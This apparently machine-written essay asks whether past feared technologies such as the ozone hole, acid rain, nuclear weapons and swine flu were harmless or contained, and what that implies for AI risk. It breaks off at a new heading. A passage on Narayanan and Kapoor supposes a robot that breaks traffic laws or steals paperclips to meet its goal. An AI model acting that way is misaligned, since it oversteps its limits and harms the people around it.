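# Were past technologies harmless, or were their dangers contained? What the survival record says about AI

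## Why a record without catastrophe has more than one explanation

People have asked for years what happened to the ozone hole, and many of them have already decided that it was never much of a problem. In July 2022 the American political commentator Matt Walsh told his Twitter followers that people had panicked about the ozone layer for years and then suddenly stopped mentioning it. He made the same claim about acid rain, as Bossinakis (2022) reported in *Skeptic Gets Demolished For Asking Why The World 'Suddenly' Stopped Caring*. Reuters' *The 'hole' in the ozone layer was a real threat* (2022) traced the same words to an Instagram post with more than 36,000 likes, and found copies whose posters added that man-made climate change must not be real either. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* describes readers' comments under British news stories that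 list the ozone hole, acid rain and the millennium bug as past hoaxes and climate change as the latest one.

The usual explanation for why people stopped talking about the ozone hole is that governments dealt with it through a treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. Another possible explanation is that the danger was overstated. The same two explanations could account for why no technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered microbes, has yet destroyed humanity. Perhaps these technologies were never as dangerous as people feared, or perhaps they were and people contained them. Which explanation is right matters for artificial intelligence (AI). If feared technologies mostly turn out harmless by themselves, their record is some reason to expect the same of AI. If people had to work to make them safe, the record is reassuring only if somebody does that work again for AI.

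### Hazard, mitigation and what remains

Three quantities help to keep the explanations apart. *Intrinsic hazard*, written h, is the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe over some period if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. *Mitigation* covers anything people do to lower that chance, such as treaties, safety devices, laboratory rules or repairs, and m is the share of the hazard that it removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Realised risk*, r, is the chance that remains:

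r = h(1 − m)

The record of what happened is evidence only about r. Suppose one technology has an intrinsic hazard of 0.1% over fifty years and nobody reduces it, so that h = 0.001, m = 0 and r = 0.001. Another has an intrinsic hazard of 10%, but people remove 99% of it, so that h = 0.1, m = 0.99 and r is again 0.001. In both cases the world has a 99.9% chance of getting through the fifty years unharmed. Someone who initially thought the two descriptions equally likely should still think so after the world survives, because survival was equally likely under both. Another fifty years of survival, with h and m unchanged, would not help them tell which description is correct.

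When the effort stops, the risk from the harmless technology stays at 0.1%, while the risk from the dangerous one rises to 10%, a hundred times higher. Arguments about the ozone hole or the millennium bug are about how much risk the effort removed, which is the product of h and m. That product is zero for the harmless technology and 9.9 percentage points for the dangerous one.

On the *low-hazard reading*, humanity survived its feared technologies mainly because h was small. On the *containment reading*, h was large and mitigation held it down. The treaty or the repair bill is evidence only that people were worried, which fits both readings, since people can spend a great deal on a danger that was never there.

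A third explanation is *luck*, meaning that r was high but no catastrophe happened. A technology with h = 0.1 and no mitigation still leaves the world intact nine times out of ten, so a single survival is hardly evidence against a high r. But if humanity had met twenty independent technologies like this, its chance of surviving them all would have been about 12%, compared with about 98% if each had a realised risk of 0.1%. A long clean record is therefore evidence against luck as the explanation for the whole record. It is not evidence against containment, since well-contained dangers produce clean records just as harmless technologies do. Luck may also still explain one or two of the cases, and the record would be misleading about those.

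Extinction complicates this because it leaves nobody to write the record. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short online post, imagines two civilisations that face asteroid strikes. One watches the sky and deflects asteroids, while the other spends nothing. Each judges its policy a success for as long as it survives, and if an asteroid destroys the second, nobody remains to revise that judgement. Neglect therefore looks better from the inside than it is, and the post concludes that people should be highly sceptical of it where extinction is at stake. This somewhat weakens the sum with twenty technologies, because even if each had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, anybody able to do the sum would be looking back on twenty survivals. How much it weakens the sum depends on whether people may count their own existence as evidence, which is contested in probability theory and which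 the post does not discuss. The difficulty arises only for disasters that leave no witnesses, unlike a thinner ozone layer or a melted reactor core, which leaves billions.

### Warnings that remove their own evidence

Preventing a disaster also removes the clearest proof that it was coming. The *preparedness paradox* is the tendency of successful prevention to make the prevented danger look unreal. People act on a warning, the harm stays small, and later observers judge the original danger by that small harm. In the notation above, they see r and mistake it for h. *Why don't we talk about acid rain and the ozone hole anymore?* includes a comparison to a heart patient who gets a stent, exercises, feels well, and concludes that the doctors invented the problem for money. The term "preparedness paradox" dates back to at least 1949, though not always in this sense, and came back into use during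 the Covid-19 pandemic.

People can mistake a contained danger for a harmless one without any ill will. On the podcast Distillations, one of the hosts recalls her childhood terror of the ozone hole and the school projects about saving the environment. Then the subject faded, and nobody told her that it was over. People who never heard a warning can make the same mistake. When a levee keeps the river out for a generation, buyers assume the land behind it doesn't flood, and they build there.

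The paradox describes an error people can make, but it doesn't show that they have made it in any given case. Anyone whose prediction of doom has failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The only way to check is to go through the old scares one at a time, as Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) did. For each problem, the blog post considers whether campaigners solved it, whether it ever existed, or whether it is as bad as ever and people have stopped caring. It credits American laws with cleaning up air and water, but lists rainforest clearance among the problems that continue while people ignore them. It traces the fear of running out of room for rubbish to a landfill shortage in New York and a much-televised barge that could find nowhere to unload, and argues that the shortage itself gave people a reason to open new landfills.

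Acid rain is hard to classify as either harmless or contained. A 1990 federal assessment, based on nearly $500 million of research, concluded that forests in the United States were not suffering serious damage, apart from red spruce at high elevations in the East. Some forest scientists objected that trees without visible symptoms might still be declining. Slate Star Codex found hardly anyone who disputes the assessment now, and provisionally concludes that the damage was real but that people exaggerated it at the time. Mitigation plainly had some effect, too. Scientific American's *Whatever happened to the ozone hole, acid rain and DDT?* reports that wet sulphate deposition, a common indicator of acid rain, fell in the United States by more than 70% between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022, after Congress capped power plant emissions.

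Sceptics argue that if acid rain had harmed the lakes, the lakes should have recovered once the pollution fell, and they did not. This is the right sort of argument, because it rests on something that should look different if the hazard was never there. Slate Star Codex checked it against a later federal report and found it mostly wrong about the water and mostly right about the life in it. Many lakes became better able to neutralise acid between 1990 and 2008, but their ecosystems lagged. Possible explanations are that a lake whose fish have died stays empty after the acid has gone, that acid stored in the surrounding land takes decades to wash out, and that emissions may not yet have fallen far enough. Neither "hoax" nor "disaster averted" fits this record, because the hazard was smaller than the campaigners said, and the effort to reduce it removed a good part but not all of it.

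A related idea is the *self-defeating prophecy*, a prediction that brings about its own failure. The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote of the "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, and Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes it as the mirror image of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs analyses only the self-fulfilling kind, in which people act on a belief and so make it true. He adds that at least some of those involved must misread the order of causes and think the belief merely reflected what was already the case. For example, depositors who ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money think they spotted a bad bank.

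The same steps run in reverse for a warning. People believe that a disaster is coming, and they act to prevent it. If they succeed and then conclude that it would never have come, they have fallen for the preparedness paradox. A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts without misleading anyone, as long as people remember why they acted, and the family behind the levee falls for the paradox with no prediction of disaster involved. Many warnings are also conditional from the start. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, recalls that the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons, in 1974, forecast an ozone loss of a few per cent in a century if use continued at existing rates. Use did not continue at those rates, so the absence of catastrophe since then neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

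Both ideas are often called the *prevention paradox*, a term that the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used for something else. Rose observed that a measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. In his figures on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 ran the lowest individual risk, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13%. A programme aimed at the high-risk group would have missed most cases, and one aimed at everybody would have asked a great many people to make an effort for no benefit they would notice. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* infers that public support for population-wide measures may be weak.

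Weak support is probably why people confuse the preparedness paradox with Rose's prevention paradox. *The paradox of prevention*, a text on public health, adds to the confusion with its title, since its point is that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens" and so earns nobody's thanks. The preparedness paradox is a mistake about the size of the danger, h. In Rose's paradox, people can know the risk exactly and still find their own share of the benefit too small to justify the effort.

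### Evidence that can tell the explanations apart

Biggs prefers to test whether a belief is self-fulfilling by experiment, changing the belief and seeing whether the outcome changes. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without its treaties and repairs, but four kinds of evidence can partly substitute for such an experiment. This evidence should look different under each explanation.

| Kind of evidence | If the hazard was low | If people contained it | If it was luck |
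|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the counterfactual (what would have happened without the mitigation) | Little harm without the effort | Grave harm without the effort, little with it | A high chance of grave harm even with the effort |
| Precautions that people withdrew | Nothing much follows | Harm or close calls increase | The danger was high before and stays high |
| Places where effort was uneven | Careless and careful places fare equally well | Careless places fare worse | Results bear little relation to effort |
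| Near misses | Few, and far from disaster on inspection | Safeguards stopped them as intended | Chance stopped them |

The most direct way to estimate h is to model what would have happened without intervention. In the 1980s, models projected that continued release of chlorofluorocarbons would leave the ozone layer essentially gone by 2050, according to UCAR's *Discovering culprits causing ozone holes*. Such models are only as reliable as the theory behind them. Chemists can test how chlorine destroys ozone, but nobody has a tested theory of how often governments start nuclear wars.

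Comparisons between times before and after precautions were withdrawn, or between places that took different amounts of care, use real outcomes, which makes them harder to dismiss. They can still mislead, because people do not distribute care at random. People tend to drop the rules they have come to think unnecessary, and to prepare hardest where they have the most to lose. A careful place may also protect a careless one, if both use the same repaired software or share the same air. Equal results then make the hazard look smaller than it was.

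A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but didn't. (The Bulletin's interview uses the term more loosely, for the ozone hole as a whole, as a danger that people managed in time.) Near misses are valuable because catastrophes are so rare. We can infer little about r from a count of zero disasters, but a good deal more from a record of thirty close calls. Interpreting them takes judgement, though. When an officer sees through a false alarm, the system may have worked, or the outcome may have depended on who was on shift, and two careful people can disagree about which.

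The cases also differ greatly in scale, and few of them threatened extinction. Acid rain killed fish and corroded statues. People feared that the millennium bug would crash aircraft or shut down hospital equipment, which would have been terrible but would have left nearly everyone alive. Of the dangers usually listed, only nuclear war and engineered disease have been seriously described as threats to the species. A value of h therefore means little unless we say which outcome it is the chance of, and we cannot simply treat a low chance of regional disaster from one technology as a low chance of extinction from another. The smaller cases can still show whether people tend to act on a warning, and whether acting helps.

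## The view that the feared technologies were never so dangerous

Most people who think the feared technologies were never so dangerous argue from the track record of those who raised the alarm, rather than from estimates of how dangerous each technology was. They say that clever, well-informed people have repeatedly predicted ruin and that it has not come.

Mueller (2026) makes this case briefly in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. Mueller is an American political scientist who has long doubted that nuclear weapons mattered as much as people think. He lists past alarms, beginning with a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells said the end of life was near and unavoidable, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain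 as anything in the world. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Mueller then discusses later fears of Japan, China and terrorism, and thinks alarmists were left with AI when those subsided.

Ben Landau-Taylor discusses some of the same material in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), but also tries to explain why the warnings keep coming. He finds no popular fear of technological doom before the First World War. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public took no notice. Then the war convinced nearly every commentator that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Since 1945 the public has feared the atomic bomb, worldwide fallout,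 nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI.

According to Landau-Taylor, these fears mostly went through the same stages. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then tell the public a vivid story of the disaster happening within a decade or two, based on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. When the disaster hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years, people gradually lose interest, although no one has refuted the argument.

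The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a broader claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, a16z, published in 2023. He wrote that every new technology that matters, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a "moral panic", which inflates a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses food predictions to make the same argument. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion.

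The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based his argument on individual health and environmental scares. In a 1995 book, for example, he argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. For about a century, serious people have confidently predicted that technology would soon destroy civilisation.
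2. None of these predictions has come true.
3. The predictions come from a recurring social process, which produces them whether or not the danger is real.
4. The latest prediction, about AI, therefore starts with a low probability, and only strong evidence of its own should raise it.

### What the failed predictions refute

The dated forecasts are the strongest part of this argument, because many people would have been alive to see them come true. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that mass starvation and collapse would arrive within the 1970s, and they did not. Many other people have wrongly predicted the decade in which civilisation would end. Even so, the failed famine forecasts are weak evidence about hazard in the sense of h, because plant breeders and governments were spreading high-yielding wheat and rice in the same years.

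Some of the forecasts were also closer to the truth than the word "failed" suggests. Mueller connects the prime minister's warning with the poison gas of the First World War, but the longer passage that Landau-Taylor quotes, from a 1932 speech by Stanley Baldwin, is about aircraft. The next war came within the decade, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. Baldwin was wrong about the scale. Landau-Taylor puts the war's toll at around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. That comparison is a fair reason to doubt claims about the end of civilisation, but it doesn't show that bombers were harmless.

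The people Mueller cites were also nearly all certain, whereas today's warnings often come with a probability. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the latest round to September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Mueller complains that such forecasts can't be proved wrong, because if humanity is still here in a decade, the forecasters can say they were 90% right.

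Mueller is correct that surviving the decade would hardly count against a forecast of 10% risk. Someone who starts at even odds between a 10% risk over the decade and no risk should still give the 10% figure a probability of about 47% after ten uneventful years. But the same reasoning weakens Mueller's own argument. Morgenthau's failed forecast shows that nuclear war was not inevitable. It doesn't show that the chance was below 10%, and it is no evidence that someone who says 10% about AI is exaggerating.

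### What the social pattern refutes

Landau-Taylor's stages are meant to explain the warnings without assuming that the dangers were real. If he is right, a warning is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that one new technology in a hundred would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and that people always warn about that one. If they also warn about half of the harmless technologies, a warning should raise our estimate of the chance that a technology is dangerous from 1% to about 2%. If they warn about every harmless technology too, our estimate should stay at 1%.

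But our estimate never drops below 1%. An alarm that goes off for everything gives no information, so it is no reason to think a technology is safe. The low prior in the last step of the argument must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the record of survival, which is as consistent with contained dangers as with harmless technologies.

Landau-Taylor accepts most of this. He separates the social pattern from the plausibility of any particular scenario, and he thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His most useful evidence for the low-hazard reading is technical and concerns nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. He points out that the great oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't send smoke up as predicted, and that stratospheric smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared much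 faster than the models implied. Unlike any number of failed prophecies, this evidence lowers the estimate of h for one route to catastrophe, if he has the physics right.

### The editorial that Mueller quotes

At one point Mueller writes that the international system Morgenthau considered unstable proved quite stable, which suggests that a New York Times editorial of the same day was essentially right: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This argument relies on containment rather than low hazard, since an innovation that needs restraining is dangerous when left alone.

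Mueller's argument doesn't depend on the editorial. He can show that Morgenthau was wrong just by pointing out that the war never came, whatever the reason. But to show that the next warning is probably empty too, he needs the danger to have been small all along, and a history of successful restraint would be evidence against that. His example also fits the editorial poorly. He says that the two sides in the Cold War abandoned their quarrel and settled nearly all their disputes with scarcely a shot fired. Both kept their nuclear weapons. This looks more like leaders who had little reason to fight than a society restraining an invention.

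The editorial is a good answer to Morgenthau's fatalism, but most of the people now warning about AI aren't fatalists. Coxon complained that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were not acting responsibly, which assumes that they could. He could fully agree with the sentence that Mueller quotes. That sentence also includes a condition, "once it decides to", and a reader whom Mueller persuades that the alarm is nonsense has less reason to make that decision.

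Landau-Taylor runs into the same difficulty with pollution. He says in his Palladium essay that the normal operation of industry was perfectly able to solve the problem, but a few sentences later he says that most wealthy countries mandated scrubbers, treatment plants and lined landfills during the 1970s. The equipment was affordable and it worked, so he is right that the pessimists underestimated industry, but governments ordered companies to install it. Clean rivers therefore don't refute a forecast of what pollution would do if it kept growing, just as the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons doesn't refute a forecast of the harm they would have done.

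### How people choose their examples

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made an argument similar to Andreessen's in the Munk Debate on AI. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers on a fast train would be unable to breathe.

All of these examples are famous because the technology turned out well. People making this argument don't mention airships, which were a dangerous way to carry passengers, or leaded petrol, which poisoned children for decades while too few people worried about it. This is *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that got through some filter, in this case proving safe. If we look only at technologies that proved safe, we are bound to find that the fears about them were exaggerated. We can't apply that finding to AI unless we already know that AI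 will prove safe, which is the question at issue.

Even one example can be evidence if it is picked fairly. Suppose we think it equally likely that 30% or 90% of alarms are false. If we draw one alarm at random from history and it is false, the probability we give to the 90% figure should rise from 50% to 75%. If an opponent of regulation instead searches for a false alarm and finds one, that probability should stay at 50%, because we already knew there was at least one to find.

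People on both sides make this mistake. Those who doubt the danger often cite coffee, which rulers once tried to suppress and billions of people now drink. It is a weak example, because many of those rulers feared political plotting in coffee houses, and people did plot there. Those who worry about AI often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in 1933, within about a day of Leo Szilard conceiving the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which few people doubted. Neither story helps us judge the danger of AI unless we know whether false alarms are more common than ignored warnings.

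This criticism only partly applies to Andreessen. He concedes in his a16z essay that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and says that people should consider the arguments for AI risk on their merits. But if so, the history of panics adds very little to his argument. Cars are also a strange item for his list, since they kill more than a million people a year even with driving licences, seat belts and crash tests.

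### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The obvious remedy is to collect the supposed false alarms systematically and check them, as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) did for health and environmental regulation. Hansen and Tickner later retold the work for the European Environment Agency. It addressed a gap in the agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings, which contained only dangers that governments had ignored. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

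The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as a *regulatory false positive*, meaning that a government acted against a danger that didn't exist. Most came from a handful of works, including Wildavsky's book. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. They accepted a case only if regulators had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist.

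| Category | Why Hansen and Tickner put cases there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third) | Evidence shows both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out (about a third) | The evidence is uncertain or scientists dispute it | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised the alarm and regulators did nothing | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
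| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive (four cases) | Regulators acted and the danger was not there | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans. The other accepted cases are the slow American approval of food irradiation, a government decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a crop disease, and the swine flu programme of 1976.

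Swine flu is the most instructive of the four cases because it was the only one in which many lives seemed to be at stake. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. Every earlier new strain that scientists knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before the programme faltered. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive but doubt that the decision was plainly wrong, given what people knew at the time. If an epidemic was a real possibility, the country was lucky to avoid it, and the warning should not be called a false alarm.

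Nitrites, which preserve cured meat, are an example of a danger that was contained and later dismissed as imaginary. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites react in the body to form compounds that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban, because nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead, they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks the reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Two critics of regulation later called the concern about nitrites one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. The original risk may have been small, but the fact that people still eat bacon doesn't show that it was, because producers changed how they make it.

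### What the low-hazard side can reply

Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 cases, and they draw the strong conclusion that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". But the 88 cases are the ones that critics of regulation offered as their best examples of false alarms. The review tests how well those examples hold up, and its result doesn't mean that only 5% of all alarms are false. Measuring that rate would require a list of all alarms, including the ones that everyone now agrees were justified.

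The researchers also sorted the cases in a way that favours precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt but objects that the criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated claimed statistical associations as known causes. With standards like these, researchers could find few false alarms even if there were many.

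The sorting looks generous in the case of nuclear power. Critics had argued that Americans were too frightened of reactor accidents. Hansen and Tickner defend the fear, but they also answer that nuclear electricity is expensive and leaves radioactive waste. The waste is a hazard. The expense is a good reason not to build a reactor, but it doesn't make the reactor dangerous.

Acid rain raises a more general problem. The low-hazard reading is about how large a danger was, while Hansen and Tickner mostly assess whether there was one. They classify acid rain as a real risk because of the damage to mountain spruce forests. Wildavsky was wrong if he meant that it did no harm. He could still reply that campaigners had warned of something much bigger, and the review has no category for a real danger that people greatly exaggerated.

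Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they set out their criteria so that others can try. They also say openly that they think regulators worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed dangers, that they suspect companies of deliberately manufacturing doubt, and that even a mistaken precaution can be worthwhile because it can prompt research and innovation. These views don't make their evidence wrong, but they are a reason to check how much the result depends on their judgement. If every case in the "jury is still out" third proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the list. That would be much weaker support for precaution, but most of the critics' own examples would still not be proven false positives.

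The best reply for the low-hazard side rests on the cases that the study excluded because no government had acted. Excluding them makes sense when studying over-regulation, but they are the most valuable cases on the list for judging intrinsic hazard. When nobody mitigates a danger, m is zero and the outcome depends on h alone. Governments never restricted coffee over the fear that it caused pancreatic cancer. Health agencies went on recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, and large studies of vaccinated children found no such link. These fears were unfounded, and no hidden effort can explain the good outcomes.

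A list of such cases involving technologies that people expected to end civilisation would be strong evidence for the low-hazard reading, but neither Mueller nor Landau-Taylor offers much of one. The closest may be the exhaustion of metals and minerals that *The Limits to Growth* warned of in 1972, since mining companies and manufacturers met the demand in the ordinary course of business. Nuclear weapons are not such a case, because governments surrounded them with guards, codes and treaties from early on.

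## Two versions of the view that people contained real dangers

People who think the dangers of past technologies were contained agree that some technologies would have done grave harm if everyone had been careless with them, but they disagree about what kind of care prevented it. Guards, codes and treaties are unusual precautions that governments adopted because nuclear weapons frightened people. Brakes on cars are a more ordinary precaution, and manufacturers added them without anyone having to fear the end of civilisation.

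In the *special-effort version*, safety depended on somebody raising an alarm, on others believing it, and on political work that might not have happened. In the *ordinary-engineering version*, safety came from the normal process of developing, selling, using and regulating a technology, and would have come even if nobody had warned of disaster.

Both versions fit the formula for realised risk if we split mitigation into two parts. Let a be the share of the hazard that ordinary work removes, and s the share of the remainder that special effort removes:

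r = h(1 − a)(1 − s)

Here h is the hazard before either kind of work. In the earlier example, a technology had a hazard of 10% and a realised risk of 0.1%. Either special effort or ordinary engineering could account for the whole reduction, so both versions can fit the same hazard and the same realised risk. They differ in what the risk would have been without the alarm, which is 10% on the special-effort version and still 0.1% on the ordinary-engineering version. Both kinds of work may also have contributed. If each removes 90% of the risk it is applied to, the realised risk is again 0.1%, but it would have been 1% without the special effort.

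### Safety that depended on warnings

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who raise alarms. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his view that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly.

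Jonas believed that people would not take enough care unless someone worked to make them. In his view, our power to change nature and ourselves grows quickly while our ability to foresee the results shrinks, and many small decisions add up to effects that nobody chose. Earlier moral philosophy dealt with close, predictable consequences and left distant ones to chance. Jonas therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which forecasters make the long-run results of a new technology vivid and the rest of us train ourselves to be moved by what might happen to later generations. His basic rule was that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

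Jonas also did not expect any political system to supply the restraint automatically. He considered whether communist states might do better than Western capitalism, since they had central planning and preached self-denial, but decided that in practice they worshipped technology and economic gain too.

Jonas's remark about injustice is fair to alarmists whose warnings averted a disaster, but people who raised a false alarm can quote it just as easily, because he gives no way to tell the two groups apart.

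Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, appeal to past dangers in a similar way. In *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that people often overreact. But they say that the threat of nuclear annihilation was real and humanity responded well, and that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone until a treaty banned them. They add that some Jews and Romani in Germany in 1935 saw the warning signs and left, while others dismissed the warnings and died. They also say that some countries overreacted and underreacted at once, by building huge battleships for the next war when they should have been building aircraft carriers. They conclude that nobody can judge a danger without looking at the details of the case.

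Of these examples, only Germany in 1935 includes a comparison between people who heeded a warning and people who did not. For nuclear war, Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the fact that the Cold War never became a direct war, which a sceptic like Mueller can explain by saying that neither side wanted to fight.

If the special-effort version is right, survival depended on five steps. Somebody had to notice the danger and speak up, others had to believe the warning, governments had to act, and the action had to work. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The real odds were probably better, because people whose first warning fails can try again. But anyone who looks back on a success sees only that every step happened, and can easily forget that one might have failed.

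A short online essay from February 2026 applies the same thought to less dramatic work. It argues that the world keeps working because people keep saving it, mostly through maintenance that nobody notices. It also argues that people are already falling for what amounts to the preparedness paradox over AI. Some see that chatbots are considerate and refuse to explain how to make bombs, and conclude that the dangers were exaggerated, although developers had to work to make chatbots behave that way. The essay calls on people in safety jobs to say publicly what the risk was, what they did, and what would have happened otherwise, because the public may stop paying for the work if they stay modest.

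### How ordinary work makes a technology safer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the ordinary-engineering version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, mostly by doing what they already do with other technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

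The courts, regulators and engineers who made cars safer, for example, didn't need to believe that cars threatened civilisation. Early cars had no seat belts or even turn signals. But cars came into use over decades, so the early crashes killed a few people at a time and left wrecks that engineers could examine. Narayanan and Kapoor note that at first nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Later, courts made manufacturers pay for injuries that their designs caused, which gave them a reason to prevent those injuries. Regulators set minimum standards, so careless companies could no longer undercut careful ones. Engineers studied the accident statistics and changed the next model.

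Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread gradually, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most of these programs still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models fail in ways developers don't foresee. The American company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease.

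Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about an AI that takes its orders too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control over something important. They call this a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology and "not a lucky accident". People who hold the special-effort version disagree, because they think much of our safety was closer to an accident than we like to admit.

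Competition can work against efforts to contain danger. When customers can't judge how safe a product is, a company that cuts corners saves money and passes the cost of accidents on to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries where this happened, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say companies stop racing to cut corners once regulation makes them pay for their own accidents.

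Their modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness caused much of this commercial failure. They may be right, but these are only a few companies, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator stepped in, so the example can't show that market pressure would have been enough. They describe social media as a case that went worse. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do. Because it is hard to trace a given harm to one product, companies lost little by neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act.

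The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader historical claim in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He writes that Western societies around 1900 tolerated shocking numbers of deaths and mutilations at work, at home and on the roads. Over the following century, people came to value life more, and governments and engineers used accident statistics to introduce many rules, devices and design changes. Death rates from such accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks, and often by 99%. Pinker complains that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will one day hand control of the world to untested machines.

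His figures compare real death rates before and after the effort, but other changes must have contributed to the decline, such as better surgery and the move from mines to offices. The figures also cover accidents that kill a few people at a time, so they don't show whether the same habits would prevent a failure that had never happened before and could happen only once.

Pinker makes the point about safeguards more sharply in a reply to critics, reprinted in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019). The AI researcher Stuart Russell had warned about the dangers of advanced AI and then listed reasons to think people would manage them. Pinker accuses him of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we need safeguards. No one builds complex machines to pursue one goal regardless of everything else,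 Pinker says, and even his food processor has a safety guard. In the notation above, he thinks we should look at h(1 − a) rather than h, because in his view no real technology arrives without ordinary precautions.

### Jets and worms

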